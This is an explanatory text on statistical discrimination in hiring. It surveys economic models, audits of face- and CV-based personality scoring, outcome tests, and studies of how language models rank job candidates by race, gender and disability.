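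The researchers applied the model to the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people who took MBAs at leading American business schools between 2000 and 2023. They compared the fifth of graduates whose combination of traits was most "desirable" with the fifth whose combination was least desirable. In their first jobs after the MBA, men in the top fifth earned 8.4% more than men in the bottom fifth, and women 11.8% more than women in the bottom fifth. Controlling for race, attractiveness, age, business school and features of the photograph reduced the gaps to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. With the same controls, the gap between white and Black graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women. Men in the top fifth for predicted tenure stayed 20% longer at their first firm than those in the bottom fifth, and women 37% longer.

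The scores are a weak guide to individuals. On their own, they explained 0.1% of the variation in business school rank among men and 1.2% among women. The 4.3% pay gap is also small compared with the overall spread in pay, since a quarter of the men earned less than about $89,000 and a quarter more than about $179,000.

"Desirable" here means whichever combination of traits goes with higher pay in the same data, so the top fifth is bound to earn more. With tens of thousands of people, chance adds little to the gap. But in a separate analysis of 217 women from top-tier schools, the same method gave a gap of about 16%, even though none of the five traits had a statistically significant effect.

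Even a strong correlation with pay would not show that the photographs reveal personality, because employers usually see a person's face before they decide what to offer, and they may prefer some faces. Jacques Junior and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged US Senate candidates' competence from their faces alone, and these judgements matched the winner in 72.4% of races. Voters may have had the same first impressions, in which case the result is not evidence of who was competent. Guenzel and colleagues control for attractiveness, but only with another model's score for it, and employers might also respond to other things in a face.

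The pay figures are estimates too. Revelio Labs, which supplied the data, calculated them from job title, company, location, experience and seniority. Two people who match on all of these get the same figure, however well each works. The study is therefore about which jobs people get. When the researchers compared people in the same occupation, the gap fell to 2.8% for men and 4.2% for women.

Guenzel and colleagues support the personality explanation by noting that their results resemble older questionnaire research, in which conscientiousness and extraversion predicted better job performance. In a 2026 version of the study, they add that people tend to work in occupations that value their estimated traits, and earn more when they do. This is harder to explain by a general preference for some faces, though recruiters might also steer people who look outgoing towards sales.

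Other results fit less well. Higher conscientiousness scores went with faster pay growth for men but slower growth for women. The estimated traits also relate to one another very differently in the two sexes. Conscientiousness and extraversion have a correlation of 0.70 among men and 0.03 among women, which raises the question of whether the scores measure the same traits in both. (The developers trained a separate model for each sex.)

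A more direct test would compare people who gave the same answers on the questionnaire. Among them, the link between photographs and pay should mostly disappear if personality explains it, and remain if employers are responding to faces. Supervisors' ratings would not show which explanation is right, because supervisors see faces too, but a measure of output that nobody judges in person might.

Guenzel and colleagues do not recommend using the scores in hiring, and call the practice "statistical discrimination in its most fundamental form". Here the group is people with similar faces. A company could equalise results across race and sex and still reject a conscientious man because he looks like people who describe themselves as careless.

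### Whether the same person gets the same score

An outsider who does not know a system's labels can still check whether it gives a person consistent scores. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) reports such a check of Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that estimate personality from CVs and LinkedIn profiles. Both companies claimed accuracy of about 80% or more, but published neither their training data nor details of how they measured it. Both products score candidates on the four DiSC traits (dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness), and Humantic AI also gives Big Five scores. The DiSC website advises against using DiSC to screen applicants.

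The researchers recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University and submitted several versions of the students' documents. The table gives the correlations between two sets of scores for the same people, as a range across traits.

| Comparison | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same CV, about a month later | Identical scores | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| CV and LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
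| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Rhea and colleagues take 0.90 as the minimum for a test used in decisions about individuals. Both products met it only when the document stayed the same. Crystal often gave the same CV different scores as a PDF and as plain text. Humantic AI appeared to take information from LinkedIn whenever a CV linked to a profile there, which made its scores look more consistent than they were. Among the 27 students whose CVs had no such link, the correlations between CV and LinkedIn scores ranged from −0.31 to 0.30.

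If two scores for a person are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the correlation between them equals γ, the reliability in Aigner and Cain's model. Crystal's lowest correlation, for dominance, would then mean that less than a quarter of the variation in its scores reflects anything stable about the person. Reliability might be higher in a more varied population, because people who resemble one another are harder to rank. But employers often compare similar candidates, which is why the researchers chose a narrow group. The audit dates from 2021, and the products may have changed since.

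The photograph model was more consistent. For 273 MBA graduates, Guenzel and colleagues compared scores from LinkedIn photographs with scores from student directory pictures taken about eight years earlier. When two people's directory scores differed by one point, their LinkedIn scores differed by 0.57 to 0.69 points on average, depending on the trait. However, faces are fairly stable, so a score based on the shape of someone's jaw would also be consistent without measuring personality. Repeated scoring also can't detect a bias in the labels, since a model that underrates every Green applicant by 5 points will do so each time.

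## Wrong beliefs about group averages and how to detect them

An employer who relies on ratings that run 5 points too low for Green recruits will believe that Green people are less skilled than they are. When decision-makers treat groups differently because of a false belief about one of them, economists call it inaccurate statistical discrimination.

Let α̂ be the average skill an employer believes a group to have, and α the true average. The employer's estimate for a person who scores y is

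q̂ = (1 − γ)α̂ + γy

which differs from the best estimate by (1 − γ)(α̂ − α). Suppose the mean skill of Green people is really 60, the same as for Blue people, but the employer believes it is 50. With a reliability of 0.5, every Green estimate is 5 points too low. When the employer's belief is correct, the errors from shrinkage cancel out within each group. Here they don't. If the employer pays people their estimated skill, Green workers earn 55 on average and produce 60, so the employer discriminates even by Aigner and Cain's group-average standard.

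### Where false averages come from

The simplest cause of a wrong belief about a group's average is a small sample. If skill has a standard deviation of 10, the average of 400 Blue recruits has a margin of error of about 1 point, while the average of 16 Green recruits has a margin of about 5. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) shows how unprejudiced firms that learn from past hires can underrate a minority in this way. Overrating is just as likely at first, but a firm that underrates a group may stop hiring from it and so never collect the data that would correct the error.

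An employer can also form a false belief by relying on data about the wrong people. It may know how skilled two groups are in the general population but not know that mainly the more skilled members of one group apply. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) gives this as an example of a false belief that a completely rational employer could hold. If only the more skilled half of a group with a mean skill of 50 applies, its applicants average 58.

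Stereotypes often exaggerate a real difference. In a model by Bordalo, Coffman, Gennaioli and Shleifer, which Onuchic reviews, people judge a group by the traits that set it apart from others. Suppose skill does average 60 among Blue people and 50 among Green people. Skill above 70 is then seven times as common in the Blue group, so someone asked to imagine a typical Blue person may think of a very able one, although five in six Blue people are below 70. Dislike of a group can also produce false beliefs, which makes mistakes harder to distinguish from prejudice.

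Small and unrepresentative samples affect statistical models too, and language models may pick up false beliefs about groups from the text they learn from.

### Competition and lasting mistakes

Aigner and Cain doubted that employers' mistakes could explain lasting discrimination, because competition should remove such mistakes. According to McCrate (2013), in *Screening for Honesty and Motivation in the Workplace*, they and other sceptics argue that uncertainty about workers creates a market for better information, and that firms that act on false stereotypes lose out to firms that don't. A mistake should be even harder to sustain than a taste for discrimination, since the prejudiced employer in Becker's model at least gets something he wants for the money he loses.

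An online experiment provides evidence that false beliefs persist. In *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019) studied a Stack Exchange question-and-answer site for mathematics with nearly 350,000 users. Users vote posts up or down, and the votes add up to a reputation score shown next to the author's username. Users with high scores get privileges, such as editing other people's posts.

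The researchers wrote original questions and posted half of them from new accounts with male or female usernames. They built up other accounts' reputations to the top quarter of the forum, randomly reassigned male and female usernames among those accounts, and used them to post the remaining questions. They used another set of new accounts to answer other users' questions.

On new accounts, questions under female names earned less reputation and fewer positive votes than questions under male names. There was no significant difference for answers. On established accounts, questions under female names earned more reputation than those under male names.

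In the researchers' model, a voter's rating of a post is an estimate like the employer's, minus a penalty c if the voter dislikes women. When a man's post and a woman's post look equally good, the gap between their ratings is

(1 − γ)(α̂ for men − α̂ for women) + c

Under the forum's guidelines, voters judge a question by whether it is interesting, useful or well researched, but they judge an answer only by whether it is correct. They can therefore judge answers more reliably, which makes the first term smaller and leaves c unchanged. A dislike of women should have reduced votes for their answers too.

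The reversal implies that voters disagreed about men's and women's ability, so some of them were wrong. If all voters had the same beliefs and knew it, equal records would narrow the gap but never reverse it. Suppose instead that men and women both average 50, but early voters believe that men average 60 and women 40. With a reliability of 0.5, a man gets a rating of 60 for work that looks like a 60, while a woman's work has to look like an 80 to get the same rating. A later voter who knows about this bias will take equal ratings as a sign that the woman's work was better.

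This reasoning assumes that voters had no other motive for favouring successful women. *Testing discrimination in practice*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, considers a similar result from 2015, when academics preferred female candidates for science and engineering posts by two to one. Possible explanations include a wish to make up for past disadvantage, a preference for a more diverse faculty, and the inference that a woman with an equal CV must be more able. The first two motives could also explain the forum votes, but less naturally, because they would have to apply to established women and not to beginners.

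The experiment is also a weak test of Aigner and Cain's claim, because voters lose nothing by misjudging a question. McCrate gives two reasons why employers, who do lose money, might still not correct a false stereotype. Employers who expect Black workers to be dishonest tend to put them in low-trust jobs and watch them more closely, and so catch more misconduct. People also tend to attribute behaviour that fits a stereotype to character, and behaviour that contradicts it to circumstances.

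### Stereotypes about honesty and work ethic

McCrate's main example is American employers' beliefs about race, honesty and motivation. In interviews with Chicago employers in the early 1990s, 37.7% ranked Black workers last for work ethic, 1.4% ranked Hispanic workers last and nobody ranked white workers last. Another 7.6% ranked Black and Hispanic workers together at the bottom, and the rest saw no difference or would not give a clear ranking. In a later study of four cities, a third of employers said Black workers lacked motivation.

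Many employers screen applicants with integrity tests, questionnaires about past theft and attitudes to theft and risk. The scores correlate with conscientiousness. According to McCrate, the large literature on these tests finds no significant difference between Black and white applicants in average scores or pass rates.

The tests do not support the stereotype, but they predict behaviour too weakly to disprove it. Of 665 published estimates of how well they predict behaviour, reviewers considered only 79 convincing. In those 79, the average correlation with later conduct ranged from 0.09 for tests aimed at theft to 0.27 for tests of misconduct more generally. If two groups differed by half a standard deviation in misconduct, a test with a correlation of 0.27 would show a gap of only about 0.14 standard deviations. Applicants can also fake their answers. Most of the research comes from the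 tests' publishers, who advertise the equal pass rates as protection against discrimination claims.

McCrate also cites a study in which employers who checked criminal records were 8.4% more likely to have hired a Black applicant for their latest vacancy, even though Black Americans are more likely to have a record. In McCrate's view, a model of statistical discrimination can produce this result only if employers overestimate how many Black applicants have a record.

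The study is consistent with false beliefs but does not establish them, because background checks can increase the hiring of Black applicants even when an employer's beliefs are correct. Suppose an employer accepts anyone whose chance of having a record is below 20%, and correctly believes that 25% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants have one. Without checks, it hires no Black applicants. With checks, it can hire the three-quarters of them who have no record.

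### When better evidence lowers a group's pay

In the June 2026 version of their article, Escudé and colleagues show that when employers have false beliefs about a group, better evidence about individuals can reduce the group's pay, even though such evidence seems an obvious remedy.

Suppose skilled workers produce 1 and unskilled workers produce 0. Half of a group is skilled, but employers believe 70% are. If employers have no useful evidence about individuals, they pay everyone 0.7. With a test that is right 80% of the time, average pay is 0.64. With perfect evidence, skilled workers get 1 and unskilled workers get 0, so the average is 0.5. Better evidence lowers the group's average pay because it reduces the effect of employers' overestimate.

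Employers believe that only 30% of one group is skilled, although it is as skilled as the other group. Its average pay rises from 0.3 with worthless evidence to 0.36 with the test and 0.5 with perfect evidence. The pay gap between the two groups falls from 0.4 to 0.27 and then to zero.

Better evidence also helps firms put workers in the right jobs. Escudé and colleagues prove that the change in a group's average pay is the sum of this benefit, which is never negative, and the effect of correcting the false belief. The correction raises pay for underrated groups and lowers it for overrated ones. This holds when more skilled workers are better at every task and higher scores indicate more skill.

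Both effects appear when there is a second task in which skilled workers produce 0.75 and unskilled workers 0.25. With no evidence, a firm that believes 70% of the group is skilled assigns everyone to the first task and pays them 0.7. With perfect evidence, correcting the firm's belief lowers average pay by 0.2, but moving unskilled workers to the second task raises it by 0.125, so average pay falls to 0.625. If the firm had instead believed that 30% were skilled, it would have started everyone in the second task at 0.4, and both effects would have raised pay.

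Improving the evidence for both groups can even widen the pay gap between them. In another of Escudé and colleagues' examples, half of each group is skilled, but employers believe that 75% of one group and 25% of the other are. Skilled workers produce 1 in a simple job and 4 in a demanding one. Unskilled workers produce 0 in the simple job and cost the firm 4 in the demanding one. Average pay depends on how often the test is right.

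| Accuracy of the test | Average pay, overrated group | Average pay, underrated group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 70% | 1.78 | 0.28 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 1.85 | 0.30 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 1.98 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

At 70% accuracy, people in the overrated group who pass the test get the demanding job, while people in the underrated group who pass still get the simple one. A slightly more accurate test makes the firm surer of everyone who passes, but the added certainty is worth much more in the demanding job. The gap starts to close quickly once the test is accurate enough for the firm to give the demanding job to members of the underrated group too.

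Nearly perfect evidence is certain to narrow the pay gap. A smaller improvement in evidence is certain to narrow it only under several conditions, including that employers overrate one group and underrate the other, and that nobody changes jobs in response. A more accurate screening tool could therefore increase pay inequality while making hiring more efficient.

The same mathematics applies when employers correctly judge a group's average but the group contains an unusual subgroup. Suppose 30% of a group is skilled, but 50% of its members from one school are. Employers who cannot tell where people studied will underrate those from that school, just as if they had a false belief about them.

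### Same credentials, different motives

Researchers often look for discrimination by comparing people with equal credentials. In a correspondence study, they send employers fictitious CVs that differ only in a detail such as the name. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes the best-known one, by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more calls than those with Black-sounding names. The difference was as large as the effect of eight more years of experience.

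Such a study can show that employers treat applicants differently, but not why. Let u be the estimated skill an employer requires. The lowest score that gets an applicant hired is

(u − (1 − γ)α̂) / γ

With a reliability of 0.5, an applicant needs a score of 2u − α̂, where u is the estimated skill the employer requires and α̂ is what the employer believes the group's average skill to be. Suppose four employers all know that Blue people average 60 and require an estimated skill of 60 from them, so Blue applicants need a score of 60.

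| Employer | True Green mean | Believed Green mean | Estimated skill required of Green applicants | Score Green applicants need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Mistaken | 60 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Prejudiced | 60 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Mistaken and prejudiced | 60 | 55 | 62.5 | 70 |

All four would respond identically to any set of fictitious applications. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues call the full set of beliefs and preferences that lead to the same treatment an isodiscrimination curve. Employers' beliefs about how varied a group is, or how reliable its test scores are, can have the same effect. Deb and Renou (2022), in *Which Wage Distributions Are Consistent with Statistical Discrimination?*, prove that yes-or-no outcomes such as interview invitations make it practically impossible to tell statistical from taste-based discrimination.

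Data on true skill would show that the first employer's belief is accurate, but would not distinguish the other three from one another. A researcher who assumed that employers know the true averages would conclude that the second employer is prejudiced.

Few researchers have allowed for wrong beliefs about group averages. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical studies of discrimination published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half tested whether the cause was taste or statistical discrimination, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

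One solution is to ask decision-makers what they believe. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues had one group of participants, the workers, answer questions. They then showed a second group, the employers, 20 of the workers' profiles. Each profile gave the worker's nationality, gender and age, along with details such as favourite films. Employers stated the most they would pay to hire each worker, and earned money for every question their hired worker had answered correctly.

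Employers offered less to Americans than to Indians, and less to women than to men. Americans and Indians had done equally well, while women had done worse than men by more than the difference in offers. When asked, employers said they expected Americans to do much worse than Indians, and women to do only slightly worse than men. Researchers usually assume that employers' beliefs are correct, and would therefore have concluded that these employers were prejudiced against Americans and against men. But the false beliefs explained most of the apparent preference for Indians.

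The researchers then told employers how each group had performed and showed them ten more profiles. Offers moved significantly toward the true averages. Employers whose stated beliefs were only a cover for dislike would have had little reason to change their offers. The stakes were real but small, and the employers were judging performance on a short quiz, so little can be inferred about ordinary hiring from the size of these effects.

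Another solution is to give decision-makers more evidence of the same kind, such as additional reviews of a worker. As the reliability of the evidence approaches 1, the effect of beliefs disappears, leaving only the effect of taste, or prejudice. This method measures prejudice but cannot distinguish false beliefs from accurate ones.

### Outcome tests

Researchers who know how decisions turned out can use an outcome test. If a bank holds Green applicants to a higher standard than Blue ones, the Green applicants who get loans should default less often. A lower default rate among Green borrowers would then be evidence of discrimination against them.

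The argument fails when the groups contain different mixtures of good and bad risks. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for loans, and the bank knows each person's chance of repaying.

| Chance of repaying | Blue applicants | Green applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 100 |
| 90% | 0 | 400 |
| 80% | 200 | 300 |
| 60% | 200 | 200 |

A bank that lends to everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying approves 800 people from each group. About 91% of the Blue borrowers repay, compared with 87% of the Green ones. A test that compares these rates suggests that the bank is harder on Blue applicants, although it applies the same cutoff to both groups.

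A second bank requires an 80% chance of repayment from Blue applicants and a 90% chance from Green applicants. It approves 500 Green applicants, of whom 91% repay, the same rate as among Blue borrowers. The bank passes the test even though it rejects 300 Green applicants who are as likely to repay as 200 Blue applicants it accepts.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The bank's standard determines who its marginal borrowers are (those it only just accepts), but the test averages over everyone it accepts. At the first bank, marginal borrowers in both groups have an 80% chance of repaying. At the second, the chance is 80% for Blue borrowers and 90% for Green ones. Outside researchers usually cannot tell which borrowers were marginal. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a "threshold test" that estimates each group's standard from other data about applicants, but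 this test relies on a statistical model of how risk varies within each group. The chapter also defends the simpler outcome test as a way to notice that one group has far more people well above the margin, which may indicate unfairness that occurred before anyone applied.

In 2025 Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel proposed a test that combines repayment rates with approval rates. It finds discrimination against a group only if the bank approves a smaller share of its members than of the other group's, and those it approves repay more often. If the bank applies the same standard to both groups and one group is safer overall, that group should have both the higher approval rate and the higher repayment rate. This is guaranteed if the ratio of the safer group's applicants to the other group's rises steadily with the chance of repaying.

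The example above does not meet that condition. The combined test would still not flag the first bank, because its approval rates are equal. But it would fail to flag the second bank, which approves Green applicants at a lower rate, because its repayment rates are the same for both groups.

Deb and Renou developed a test that requires only wage data. If two groups are equally productive on average and employers' beliefs are correct, employers' estimates of productivity have the same average for both groups. One group's estimates therefore cannot be lower than the other's at every point in the distribution. If pay rises with estimated productivity in the same way for everyone, that group's pay cannot be lower at every point either. Deb and Renou show that statistical discrimination can explain a pair of wage distributions only if neither is higher than the other throughout.

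American wages fail this test because in 2019, Black workers' hourly pay was 91% of white workers' at the 10th percentile, 76% at the median and 65% at the 95th percentile. These figures are not adjusted for education or occupation, so average productivity may differ between the groups. Deb and Renou also cite a study of eleven European countries in which men earned more than women at every percentile reported, after controlling for education, occupation and other characteristics. If productivity still differs after such controls, researchers can set an upper limit on the difference and check whether the pay gap is larger than that limit would allow.

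Deb and Renou interpret a failed test as evidence of bias, but a false belief would produce the same pattern. The mistaken employer in the first example lowers every Green estimate by 5 points, which lowers Green pay at every percentile. Outcome tests have the same weakness. If a bank wrongly believes that Green applicants with an 80% chance of repaying have a 70% chance, it will turn them away just as a prejudiced bank would, and an outcome test could not distinguish the two banks even with a perfect measure of which applicants are at the margin.

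### What employers learn over time

Researchers can also test what employers believed at the start of a worker's career by tracking how pay changes over time. *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (Altonji and Pierret, 2001) used a survey that followed young Americans from 1979 and recorded their scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, an aptitude test. Employers did not usually see these scores. If employers use schooling as a proxy for ability when they hire, pay should depend less on schooling and more on the test score as employers learn how well people work.

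The main sample contained 2,976 white and Black men. A test score one standard deviation higher was associated with essentially no difference in pay at the start of their careers, but with about 7% higher pay after ten years. Over the same period, the pay gain from an extra year of schooling fell from about 9% to 6%. A sibling's pay, which employers also rarely know, was almost unrelated to a man's own pay when he started work but strongly related to it ten years later.

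If employers had used race as they used schooling, Black men should have started with lower pay than white men with the same schooling and test scores, and the gap should have stayed the same or narrowed with experience. But Altonji and Pierret found almost no gap at the start and a gap of about 12% after ten years. They concluded that statistical discrimination by race played a relatively minor part in the pay gap.

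The finding also counts against the idea that employers start with a large false belief about Black workers and gradually correct it, since the wage gap would then shrink. But the estimate of the starting gap has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so a substantial false belief could go undetected. Altonji and Pierret add that unequal access to training, or more prejudice in senior posts, could explain why the gap widens. They studied only wages, so the results do not include people whom employers refused to hire.

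### Direct and systemic discrimination

All these tests depend on which people the researcher treats as equal. The economists Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas distinguish direct from systemic discrimination. Direct discrimination is a difference in treatment between people who look the same to the decision-maker apart from their group. Systemic discrimination is the further difference in treatment between equally qualified people that arises because their credentials or other features differ. Onuchic discusses their work alongside that of the sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager, who complain that economists overlook discrimination caused by an organisation's rules, which can happen without prejudice or guesses based on group averages.

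In the earlier address example, an employer who knows everyone's group gives equally skilled Blue and Green applicants estimates 10 points apart, and the whole gap is direct discrimination. With the group-blind model, there is no direct discrimination, but a gap of 3.6 points remains. This gap is all systemic because it arises only from where people live, so an auditor who changed only the group on each application would not detect it.

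Even direct discrimination is hard to isolate, because people infer someone's race partly from the credentials that researchers try to hold constant. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (Rose, 2022) cites a study of two names, Bria and Tamika. About 80% of the children given each name were recorded as Black at birth, but mothers of Brias were nearly four times as likely as mothers of Tamikas to have been to college. Close to 90% of respondents associated the name Tamika with being Black, compared with fewer than 30% for Bria. A CV study that used Bria would therefore find less discrimination than one that used Tamika, even if employers were equally prejudiced in both.

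The same problem affects studies of wages. The wage gap between Black and white Americans shrinks considerably when researchers control for education, region and test scores, which suggests that much of it reflects skills. But Rose finds that Black and white workers who are similar on these measures are also more alike in skin shade and in how they speak. If employers respond mainly to speech, the controls explain 40% less of the gap than they appear to.

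## Language models as judges of job candidates

A company that fits a model to its own past recruits has some record of how they performed, even if that record is a biased rating, whereas a general-purpose language model judges applicants without any such record.

Developers build these models in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and so picks up associations between groups and traits from the way people write about them. In post-training, the developer trains this base model further on selected examples and feedback, so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. The public uses the resulting instruction-tuned model. Neither stage depends on data about individual workers' actual productivity, so nothing in training ensures that the model's implicit estimate of a group's average (α̂) matches the true average (α).

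### How post-training changes associations

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Both versions had the same pre-training, so differences between them come from post-training. When prompts asked directly whether the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet", post-training cut the rate of biased answers from 50% to 8%. Other prompts asked the model to match the words itself, and the share of those answers that paired "black" with the negative word rose from 64% to 91% after post-training. Chance would give 50%.

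Part of that rise may have little to do with people. Telling the instruction-tuned model that the words were colours barely changed its answers. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it paired the Black names with the negative words only 39% of the time. Sun and colleagues argue that post-training suppresses a stereotype only when the model represents the subject as race. In a smaller Llama 3 model, they replaced the internal representation of "black" and "white" with one taken from a phrase about race, and the negative pairings fell from 97% to 71%. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports a milder split in two small Llama 3.2 models, where post-training reduced explicit bias but left implicit associations about the same.

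Post-training may therefore affect a CV that states someone's race differently from one that only hints at it.

### Choices between candidates in 177 occupations

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested nine base and 20 instruction-tuned models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from official data on the education, experience and skills it requires, drawing each qualification independently. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help turn these profiles into CVs without names or pronouns. They then made eight versions of each CV by adding a block that stated the candidate's gender, their race (Black or white) and whether they reported a disability.

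Each model chose between two different candidates in 400 random pairs per occupation, or 70,800 pairs in all, with the CVs in random order. Because every qualification was a known number, the researchers could estimate how much each one counted:

log(odds of choosing candidate 1 over candidate 2) = sum of (weight × difference between the candidates)

A weight of 0.119 for being a woman multiplies the odds by about 1.13. The table shows such effects as percentages, alongside the differences in employers' positive responses found in an analysis of 169 correspondence experiments.

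| Comparison | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black compared with white candidates | +2% | +8% | −32% |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | −3% | −6% | −41% |

Given a man and a woman with the same qualifications, the instruction-tuned models would pick the woman about 53% of the time. Being a woman helped a candidate roughly as much as one more year of education, or just under three more months of work experience. All 20 instruction-tuned models favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. On average the models penalised disabled candidates, though some favoured them.

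The human figures are only a rough comparison. Employers in correspondence experiments decide whether to respond to an application and usually have to infer race from a name, while these models had to choose between two people whose race was given in a labelled field. The human gap also varies in size, and one large experiment with Fortune 500 firms, which Wang and colleagues cite as a check, found a racial gap of only about 9%.

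Wang and colleagues compared ten instruction-tuned models with their base versions to isolate the effect of post-training. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the base models chose almost at random. Post-training also increased the weights on education, experience, grades and skills, by 235 to 352%. A model that applied the same priorities more consistently would show larger weights on everything, so the demographic weights are more informative when compared with the others. Being a woman was worth about 1.2 years of education before post-training and 1.3 years after it. Being Black was worth 0.9 years before and 1.0 after, while the disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. Relative to grades, whose weight grew less, the advantages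 for women and Black candidates rose by 40 to 50%, and the disability penalty still fell. These ratios are imprecise because the base weights are small and imprecise. Post-training clearly made group membership matter more to who gets chosen, but much of the increase came as the models became more decisive overall.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the disability penalty in Olmo 3, a family of models whose training data are public. Among 110,295 post-training examples about safety, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.8% mentioned gender and 5.1% mentioned race. Examples that advocated a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the idea that models learn to favour a group from post-training examples that advocate its equal standing. But the study compared only three groups in one family of models. Retraining a model with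 more examples about disability would be a stronger test.

### Larger rewards for skill and larger penalties for missing experience

Wang and colleagues found two patterns that they compare to statistical discrimination by human employers. First, instruction-tuned models give more weight to the same credentials in some groups than in others. One standard deviation more skill raises the odds of selection by 39% for a white man with a disability. Among candidates without a disability, the increase is 21% for a white man, 38% for a white woman and 36% for a Black man. Each extra year of work experience also counts slightly more for women and Black candidates, but slightly less for disabled candidates. Grades and technical skills count about the same for everyone.

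In Aigner and Cain's model, an employer would reward women's skills more if it thought the evidence about women was more reliable. Aigner and Cain expected the opposite for Black workers, and human employers have behaved as they predicted. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier finding that better CVs helped white candidates substantially but brought Black candidates no comparable gain. Women's skills might also be rewarded more because a woman may have had to meet a higher standard than a man to earn the same record, as Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg proposed for the mathematics forum.

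The second pattern concerns candidates with no work experience. Their CVs also lacked the descriptions of past jobs that revealed their general skills, so the models had less evidence about them. An employer who thinks a group is less skilled on average should mark its members down most in this situation, because the estimate then depends more on the group mean. Wang and colleagues report additional penalties for all three groups. These are the gaps their estimates imply between two otherwise identical candidates:

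| Comparison | Both have work experience | Neither has work experience |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +15% | +10% |
| Black compared with white candidates | +10% | +8% |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | −7% | −11% |

The change for Black candidates could easily be due to chance across the 20 instruction-tuned models, though it is clearer in the ten matched pairs. For women and Black candidates, the "penalty" only reduces an advantage. An employer who expected less of women would put them behind men when it had little information about the candidates, but the models still put women ahead. Only the results for disabled candidates resemble those of an employer with a low opinion of the group.

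According to Wang and colleagues, it "remains open" whether the models' inferences about groups are accurate. Their experiment could not settle this because the candidates were invented and had no actual productivity.

### Audits that use names

Most audits signal race or gender through names, as correspondence studies do. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real American job advertisements. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The models saw one profile at a time and answered yes or no on whether to invite the candidate to a telephone interview.

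GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered yes 2.1 percentage points more often for white names than for Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of 12 later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

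Gao and colleagues compare GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap with the 1.6-point gap in the experiment with Fortune 500 firms. But GPT-3.5 Turbo output "yes" for 91% of candidates, so its gap is a relative difference of only about 2%. The reversal over time also depends on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal, which fits the results from matched base models, but they cannot show this with their own data.

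Other audits have had conflicting results. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large experiment in which several models gave higher scores to candidates with female names but lower scores to those with Black male names when qualifications were comparable. It also describes one study from India that found models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, and another that found no significant effect of names associated with caste, gender or region.

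A model can also treat each group's credentials differently even when the average gap between groups is zero. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, studied this at Malt, a European freelance marketplace. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers from every combination of experience, skills, daily rate, reputation on the platform and other attributes, and matched each with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, rated the chance of hiring on a ten-point scale.

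Having too little experience lowered a freelancer's score by 2.25 points, and having no reputation on the platform lowered it by 1.2. On average, a European woman's name or an Arabic man's name changed the score by no more than 0.002 points compared with a European man's name. But when the name was Arabic, the penalty for having no reputation was 0.07 points larger and the penalty for too little experience was 0.07 points smaller. The larger reputation penalty is what statistical discrimination would predict, while the smaller experience penalty is the opposite. Both differences are tiny compared with the penalties themselves.

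The average result also depended on the task. Names affected the outcome more when the model ranked three freelancers against one another than when it scored them separately. Female names significantly lowered the score for writers of search-optimised web content. These results come from one model and two occupations.

### How the design of an audit affects its result

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how a request indicates the user's race or gender. They gave three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. Some requests stated the user's race or gender, while others gave a name, included an earlier conversation or, for race, used African American English.

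The researchers compared the direction of the gap across these cues for each combination of model and task. In eight of nine combinations, the model favoured Black users with at least one cue and white users with another, by margins too large to attribute to chance. The gender gap also reversed between cues in eight of nine combinations. An audit using only one cue would have found a gap in the opposite direction from most of the other cues about a third of the time for race and a quarter of the time for gender.

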